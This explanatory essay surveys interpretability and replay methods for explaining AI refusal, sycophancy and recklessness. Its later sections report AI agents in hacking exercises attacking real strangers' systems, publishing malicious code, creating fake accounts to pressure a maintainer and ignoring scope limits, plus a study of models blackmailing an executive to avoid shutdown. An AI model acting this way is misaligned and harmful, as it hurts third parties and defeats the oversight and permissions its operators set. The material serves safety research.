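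In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along almost any of them had the same effect on how often the models refused. The team balanced the test set so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Steering along any of the directions made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of both. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another made it curtly express confusion.

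Differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues saw much the same trade-off at weaker settings. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in Qwen, where it left both refusal rates roughly unchanged.

However, when Gemma had refused a pooled set of harmful requests, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of the refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together turned 81%. Several routes to refusal would produce this pattern, because activating any one would cause a refusal, but blocking one would leave the others open.

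The routes partly overlap, however. The team also used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features that all kinds of refusal shared, and a long tail specific to one or a few kinds.

Even a single direction might respond to different things in different models, so two models with the same refusal rate may refuse for different reasons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) took 42 pairs of matched requests and patched the model's activations, copying parts of them from one request into the processing of the other. In the open model OLMo-3, patching a single direction for harm affected refusal about as much as patching a broader set of moral directions, whereas the model's moral judgments kept changing as the patched set grew. OLMo-3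 seems to refuse because it detects harm, without using most of what it represents about right and wrong. Less direct evidence suggests that Llama draws on broader moral content, and that GPT-OSS's written reasoning can change whether it refuses.

Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 also lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, with almost no effect on its moral judgments. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability of necessity is at least $(0.25 - 0)/0.25 = 1$, so the direction was needed for essentially every one of those refusals, whatever we assume about the random draws. This is unusually strong evidence about individual outputs, but it doesn't explain why the model refused one request and not another. To explain that, we also need to know what activated the direction.

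### Separate kinds of flattery

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether two behaviours described as sycophantic share a mechanism. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, the model might agree (sycophantic agreement), and it might also call the user brilliant (sycophantic praise). The team compared both with genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a correct claim. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

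In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Between those layers, the model began to represent agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even though both replies repeat what the user said. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

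Steering confirmed that the behaviours can change separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The behaviours were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

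These experiments mainly show what the directions can produce. In the main test, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so steering had little natural sycophantic agreement to remove. The team did get selective effects on a harder test, where the unsteered model endorsed users' misinformation in about half of its answers.

The evidence is weaker for praise, which is what the poet received. Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves added the compliments to the model's answers, and they had no realistic test of praise. They also didn't separate deserved praise from undeserved, so their praise direction might be just as active when a model rightly calls a good poem superb.

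If agreement and praise are separate, a single sycophancy score is a weighted average of the two, and the evaluators set the weights when they choose the prompts. Suppose a test consists partly of false claims and partly of weak poems:

| | Accepts false claims | Overpraises poems | Score with 50% poems | Score with 75% poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model F | 10% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

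The models tie on the first test, but F appears twice as sycophantic as E on the second. A poet who knew only that a model scored 30% could not tell whether it overpraises one poem in ten or one in two. Training Model E to stop overpraising poems would lower its score a little but leave its main fault uncorrected.

Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" as a whole with one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues say these include Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on "persona vectors" automated the search for directions that match character traits. This doesn't show that there is only one state, because a single direction can combine two others. If the direction for agreement were (4, 0) and the direction for praise were (0, 4), their average would be (2, 2), and adding it to the model's activations would increase both behaviours.

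Sycophancy is also more unified in some models than in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving up a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the internal directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and steering with either affected both behaviours about equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the opinion direction changed how often Llama endorsed opinions by 59 points, while the fact direction changed it by only 19. Saying that a model gave in because it is sycophantic may therefore refer to something fairly unified in Gemma but to at least two things in Llama.

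### Readings before and during a reply

A reading of the model's activations taken before a reply begins can't show whether that particular reply will be flattering. The activations at that point depend only on the weights and the prompt, so the reading for the second poet's message would be the same before a flattering reply as before an honest one. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) studies forecasts made before the first word of an answer. When it uses such a reading, it has to give all four sampled answers to a prompt the same score.

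High correlations between early readings and later behaviour can also be misleading. Suppose researchers test a model under ten system prompts, ranging from an order to be brutally honest to an order to flatter everyone. The readings and the amount of flattery would both vary widely and would probably rise together, but anyone who read the system prompts could make the same forecast. A company uses one system prompt for a given product, so it needs to know how well the readings predict behaviour among users who all get that prompt.

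Readings taken during a reply can differ between two replies to the same message. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence to estimate how strongly a reasoning model was leaning towards a user's wrong answer. It measured the lean as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}$$

so the number falls as the model moves towards the user. The activations did track this lean. In the Qwen models, though, a classifier that saw only the text did about as well as one that saw the activations, except at the sentences with the greatest influence, where the activations had an advantage of 3–5%.

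Readings taken partway through a response are also hard to interpret. Once the software has sampled "superb", that word is part of the text the model is processing. A high reading at the next sentence might reflect a state that led to "superb" or one that arose because "superb" was already in the text.

### One feature across many situations

If one internal state causes a propensity, it should affect behaviour in more than one setting. Zhang, Wang and Su tested this in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), using five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They asked whether the model has internal features that correspond to the traits, whether changing those features shifts its choices across situations, and whether the same changes affect broader social tasks in the ways expected from research on people.

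To find the features, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait. Each pair had two reactions to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. When they reworded everything, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature wasn't just responding to particular words.

Next, they steered each feature up and down while the model advised people in everyday situations. The table shows how often it chose the option that was high in the trait:

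| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

At least 94% of the answers stayed coherent and followed the instructions. Checking this matters because a cruder steering method appeared to raise neuroticism to 93% but left only 14% of the answers usable.

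The same features also changed performance on a test of social skills. Steering agreeableness up helped the model manage anger but hurt its performance on some tasks that called for self-assertion. Steering neuroticism up weakened rule following and goal regulation. Zhang and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with studies of people, and some of them are. But steering neuroticism up also improved the model's "capacity for social warmth", which would be surprising in an anxious person. Some matches are likely to occur by chance, because the test covers many skills and there is a large literature to compare them with.

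Still, this is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation between two tests, because the researchers changed one thing and saw effects in several places. But it is evidence about what the features can produce when steered. The team set a low bar for keeping a candidate feature, requiring a clear effect on only one test question, and openness still barely moved. They also recorded the features' normal activity, but only while the model was reading reactions written by another model. Those recordings don't show whether the same features are active when this model gives agreeable or anxious advice without steering.

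### From steering to the cause of one reply

Steering can change a model's behavior without recreating anything that normally happens inside it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares the size of successful steering vectors with the natural change in activations between two tasks. In the two cases examined, the vectors were 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering at the natural size did very little. So a developer who stops a model flattering people with a large steering vector has found a useful control, but not necessarily the state that caused the flattery.

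Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, came closer to explaining particular outputs. They gave two models moral dilemmas from an online forum, with and without a user's remark that the poster seemed to be in the wrong. The remark lowered one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the other's from 72.3% to 62.5%. In 500 responses from each model, the researchers found only 4 acknowledgments of the remark from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

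Sampled responses vary so much that it is hard to compare them word by word. Im and colleagues therefore took a response that the model had already written and held it fixed. At every position, they compared the probabilities of the next token with the remark in the prompt and without it. If $D$ is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $L$ is the difference that remains after a change to the activations, the change recovers a share of the remark's effect equal to

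$$1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

They first trained a small network to find the places where changes mattered most. These were the question itself and, surprisingly, "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They then patched those places with the model's own activations from the other version of the prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, well above the result of patching the same number of random positions.

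These activations came from the model's normal processing, so they avoid the problem of oversized steering. But more than 80% of the remark's effect remained, and the percentages are averages over many responses. The comparison also holds the response fixed. If the second poet's reply already says "superb", the words after it will be much the same with or without her opinion, so comparing them reveals little about whether the model would have written "superb" in the first place.

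The study also traces how a trigger, a user's remark, affects the model's internal processing. It doesn't identify a standing state of sycophancy that made the model susceptible to such remarks.

| Study | Can produce the behaviour | Normally active | Needed for this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson (OLMo-3) | not the main test | yes | yes, for nearly all refusals tested |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | yes | yes for agreement; praise was added | not shown |
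| Baez and colleagues | yes | yes | not shown |
| *Sycophantic Anchors* | not shown | yes | not shown |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes, weakly for openness | only when reading | not shown |
| Im and colleagues | partly | yes | partly, on average |

To test directly whether a candidate direction is behind the flattery, evaluators could remove it, keep everything else the same, and sample new replies to the poet's exact message. If the chance of flattery fell from 60% to 15%, the probability that the direction had been needed for the flattering reply she received would be at least $(0.6 - 0.15)/0.6$, or 75%. Evaluators would also have to remove some unrelated directions of similar size, to check whether any such disturbance reduces flattery.

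### Whether these methods are too fragile

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that research looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models is wrong to start by looking inside the models. Such research typically finds an internal state, checks it against a list of features that a belief should have, and calls it a belief if it fits.

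They think this method is too fragile, because the same evidence usually fits other interpretations. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might instead track what experts widely believe. One early truth classifier failed when researchers added "not" to the sentences. Even a more robust direction might not distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence. We tell belief from acceptance in people by changing the stakes and the evidence and watching how they act.

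Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never work out that flight exists. Biologists have to see birds flying before they can ask what feathers contribute. Likewise, Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, and to use tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

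The same objection applies to propensities. A direction computed from flattering and honest replies might track exclamation marks or a cheerful tone rather than flattery. The praise direction, for example, can't separate deserved from undeserved compliments.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, provide evidence for the same view. They built a system that detects odd behaviour in a model and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The team also asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often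 described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

To find out what in a message triggered a reply, evaluators should usually edit the message. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. Their findings therefore count against explanations based on reading activations, but don't show how much intervening on activations can explain.

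The best reply to Friedman and Duede accepts that behaviour comes first. Researchers who study refusal and sycophancy already label outputs by what the model did before they look for a direction, and they judge the direction by what the model does when they change it. They don't have to decide whether the model has desires. Friedman and Duede allow that work on mechanisms may produce important results, and deny only that it provides most of the explanation.

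Examining a model's internals gives researchers a way to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Gemma and Llama both give in to users on facts and on opinions, so a combined score would not distinguish them. Steering experiments by Baez and colleagues show that one intervention should reduce both faults in Gemma, whereas Llama needs two. Steering Llama with separate directions reduced its rate of opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

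An internal test might also help distinguish a flattering reply from a misjudgment that reads exactly like it, a problem that behavioural tests left unsolved. If the two produce different activation patterns, researchers could sort the replies one by one. They would first have to check those patterns against behaviour, using some poems that the model ranks correctly when no author is present and others that it always overrates. Vennemeyer and colleagues excluded questions that the model couldn't answer, so their directions have not yet been checked in this way.

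## What replaying a recorded run shows about its causes

The log of an AI agent's run usually contains everything the model read and wrote, so anyone with the log and the model can restart the model from any point in the run. This is called resampling. Investigators cut the log just before an action, let the model continue many times, and count how often the action recurs. They then change one thing in the log, such as a user's remark, and count again. They can't restore the outside world this way, so in longer replays another model usually simulates the results of the agent's tool calls.

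Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's files at step 40, and 70% of replays from step 39 end in the same deletion. When the investigators remove the user's opening remark that the disk is nearly full, the figure drops to 20%, so the remark made the deletion much more likely. But if they leave the remark in and restart from step 10, only 5% of replays end in a deletion, so reporting only the 70% would make a rare outcome look common. Something between steps 10 and 39 must have raised the chance, and replays from the steps in between can show where it rose.

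A replay is a new sample, so it helps estimate how likely an action was, but it can't recover what the original random draw would have produced after the edit.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning often includes a motive. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used replays to test whether such motives affect what a model does. In its main scenario, designed by other researchers, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning may include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggests that they blackmail Kyle in order to survive.

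The team collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence of the reasoning, they cut the record just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Models often repeat an idea a few lines after somebody removes it, so the team kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They sorted the results into six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown, and measured the importance of a sentence $S$ as

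$$D_{KL}\big(p(\text{outcome} \mid S\text{'s idea never appears}) \,\|\, p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\big)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. By a standard inequality, two sets of probabilities with divergence $D$ can't differ by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ on any outcome, so removing these sentences changed the chance of blackmail by at most about four percentage points on average. They were also the easiest sentences to remove, and usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

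This shows that *writing* about survival made little difference, but the threat of shutdown could still have mattered. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The hint had gradually biased the reasoning, and a threat of shutdown could also bias reasoning that never mentions survival. To test for that, researchers would have to remove the threat from the scenario, as UK AISI did when it studied refusals.

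In the same study, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, had almost no effect on the outcome. The effects were much larger when the team sampled many possible next sentences from the model and inserted one that expressed doubt, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail altogether. A model may ignore or quickly correct a sentence it would never have written, so an edit may have no effect only because the inserted sentence was unlike the model's own writing.

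### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's 2026 incidents involved real victims. Claude models in simulated hacking exercises were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, came to light later.

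In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as "closer to operational failures". It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". The main evidence for this was the models' written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

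One reason for the change was a test of how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of them were likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1%. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

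Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It answered yes nearly nine times out of ten soon after settling on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

The replays tested the July explanation most directly. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic restarted the run from action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding text to include signs that the network was real. The model then stated that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

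This isn't the problem that Macar and colleagues found with handwritten edits, because the model clearly noticed the signs and wrote about them.

The July explanation was still partly right. When Anthropic added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing instead. Mythos 5 would therefore have acted differently had it been certain that the target was real, although doubt about whether it was real made almost no difference.

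The replay results give "recklessness" a more definite meaning than "often does reckless things". In the terms of Voudouris and colleagues, it describes a response curve, here how the attack rate changes with the chance of harming a stranger. A cautious agent's rate would fall steeply as soon as that chance was fair. Mythos 5's rate stayed level while its output described the target as possibly real, and fell only when the record made it certain that the target was real. "Biased reasoning" is a different fault, in which the model gives the evidence too little weight. Correcting either fault might have prevented the attack.

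The results were different for Opus 4.7, which had correctly recognised that its target was a real company. In unedited replays, it engaged with the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed this, at 67%. But a notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 seems to have misjudged whether its target was real, while Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged whether it had permission. It is fair to call both models reckless, but a developer could not learn from that description which warning would have stopped each of them.

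### Momentum and training

Anthropic also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of replays, whereas without it the model never stopped. When Anthropic placed the reminder earlier, so that some of the model's own activity came after it, the effect faded quickly:

| Model turns after the reminder | Replays that stopped |
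|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The weights and the instruction were the same in every row, so what the model had just been doing partly caused each harmful action. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A test that puts the rules in the last message before a decision would greatly overestimate how well Mythos 5 obeys them on a long task.

To learn why Mythos 5 had these tendencies, Anthropic looked at its training, which had left out some tasks meant to teach a model its limits, such as impossible tasks where the model is rewarded only for admitting it can't do them. Anthropic later took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks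 about 2.8.

The retrained model was tested on the same scenarios, so the change in scores supports the claim that training contributed to the model's biased reasoning. However, the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, and Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause. A more direct test would run the retrained model from action 67 of the real incident.

Anthropic's readings of the model's activations added little. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 had explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. That might indicate hidden doubt, but the tool can also produce text with no basis in the activations. Other readings seemed to show the model rationalising. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing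 at the time, so the text may only have reflected that argument. The company treats these results as weak evidence.

### The stop that rarely happened again

The research model's behaviour looks much better. It had lost access to its assigned target, concluded that the internet was a replica, and attacked a system belonging to strangers. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Somebody who read only the log would probably say that the model had mistaken the real internet for a replica, but was careful about real people and so stopped once it discovered its mistake.

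When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

| Change to the record | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Real company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the setting is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins neutrally | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the setting is real | 100% |

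The real name was clearly a cause of the stop. The model stopped in 5.5% of replays with the name and in none without it, so by Tian and Pearl's formula the probability that the name was necessary for the stop is $(0.055 - 0)/0.055 = 1$. It was also a very weak cause, since the model carried on in the other 94.5% of replays with the name.

In the last row, the model always stopped once its reasoning stated that the setting was real. So the random draws that mattered in the original run were probably the ones that led the model to write this down, after which a stop was likely. But a sentence that Anthropic inserted may work differently from one the model wrote itself. Even the neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%.

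The explanation is then that the model gave up the attack because it saw a real company's name and happened to treat it as proof that the company was real. Jeffrey and Railton would accept this explanation even though the model was unlikely to stop, but it doesn't explain why the model stopped *rather than* carrying on.

A propensity to caution would be a misleading explanation of why the model stopped, since its strong tendency at that point was to continue. Anscombe's remark about vanity applies here, because a model can stop out of caution once without being a cautious model. But Anthropic also put eight other models at the same point, and the comparison complicates this. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, Mythos 5 in fewer than 1%, and the other six never did. The research model was reckless by any ordinary standard, but it was more likely to stop than most of the other models.

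It also matters whether we ask why the model stopped at that point or why it stopped at all. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would have been $1 - 0.945^{10}$, or about 43%. It could then have been fairly likely to stop at some point, even though it was unlikely to stop at that particular one. But if the reasons it continued once would tend to make it continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

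Other parts of the run recurred much more reliably. When Anthropic replayed the long stretch in which the model considered whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that the internet was a simulation, so this mistake was typical of it in that situation. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The lack of that option in the original run probably contributed to everything that followed. The stop was the least typical part of the run, and judging the model by it would have been badly misleading.

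### Putting other models in the same place

Replaying one model's recorded run with a different model keeps the situation fixed and changes the weights. Anthropic did this from a point just before the harmful actions in each of the three incidents. The table shows how often each model did not proceed on the next turn.

| | Mythos 5's record | Research model's record | Opus 4.7's record |
|---|---|---|---|
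| The model that made the record | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

In the first column, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 continued from exactly the same text, and Mythos 5 usually went ahead while Opus 5 always held back. Something about Mythos 5 must have contributed to its attack, which supports the view that a propensity is a real property of the model. But as with sending a poem to a blunter model, the comparison can't show which property it was. It's also hard to speak of a single tendency to hold back in Opus 5, because it almost always went ahead when continuing from the research model's record.

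Anthropic chose these points because the original model had done something harmful there, so the comparison probably makes the newer models look better than they are. If it had chosen the moments when Mythos 5.1 behaved worst, Mythos 5 might sometimes have looked like the safer model. The newer models were also continuing a history that another model had written. Anthropic therefore says these replays aren't a reliable measure of how likely the newer models are to behave this way.

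It also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran them from the start, 150 times per model. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that something was fake, which was true because these were simulations. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these cases. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people were bots or actors. These statements fit the July and September explanations equally well, because a model determined to finish its task could also make them as an excuse.

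Anthropic's tests before release had found only milder recklessness. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. In a sense, Anthropic knew about the propensity, but it had not measured it under the conditions that mattered.

### The UK institute's replays

UK AISI also had an incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm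 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run for the institute. When a run grows too long for a model to process, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. With all 16, the summary stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

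The team then added a section whose heading was an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%.

These results partly match Anthropic's replays of its own incident. In both, evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said about the target but not how often it attacked. Direct orders worked much better, stopping the attack in 90% of Anthropic's replays when the reminder came last and in 88% of the institute's. The institute's order also came last, at the end of the summary, so at first there was no later model activity to override it.

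Anthropic's and the institute's results differ on whether a plain statement of fact changes what the model does. In Anthropic's replays, a single line saying that a host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5's planned upload every time. The institute's clarifications included the phrase "live public internet, not a sandbox", and the attack continued anyway. The difference may be due to how far the model had got in each run. Anthropic's line was attached to the connection that the model was about to use, before it had committed to its plan. The institute's was one of dozens of lines in a summary of an attack already under way, and the summary still listed ways to continue it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the momentum that Anthropic found.

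The two rates for the institute's incident also measure different things. Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in 21% of whole runs, but continued the attack in 100% of replays from a point well into the worst run. The replays are good evidence about why it didn't stop but much weaker evidence about why it started, just as a model's willingness to continue sabotage doesn't show whether it would start any.

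### Asking the model separately

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model questions about the edited summaries instead of letting it continue. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It attacked when given the same summary without a question. So the model attacked even though it could judge the situation correctly.

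Most of the other models showed a similar gap, but when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. In 90% of responses, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers do. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them favored simulation. Ordinary carelessness should also have produced some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real.

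The team then took the replays with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this. Another model, which saw only the tool calls and their results, judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in one. Anthropic had seen the same trend in its own incident. The attack seems to have at least partly caused the stated belief, whereas the July explanation had assumed that the belief caused the attack.

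An automated monitor can be misled in the same way as a human reader. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on its own Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% without it.

### Why newer models did better

UK AISI also ran a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, counting how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The results differ a lot from those of Anthropic's simulations, which counted a wider range of severely harmful actions:

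| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the worst of the four models in both evaluations, so the claim that it is unusually reckless doesn't depend on one team's design. But the size of Opus 5's improvement over it varies with the design. Mythos 5 is a little under three times as likely to cause harm as Opus 5 by Anthropic's figures, and 60 times as likely by the institute's.

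XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic's retraining experiment supports the training explanation. The institute found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. It can't rule out that this greater awareness explains the lower rates. Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack in the replays, showed more awareness in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

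Replays could help separate the two explanations. Investigators could restart a newer model from points where its reasoning mentions a test, remove the mention, and prevent it from returning, as Macar and colleagues did with mentions of self-preservation. If the model then attacked more often, its suspicion of a test had been making it attack less. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.
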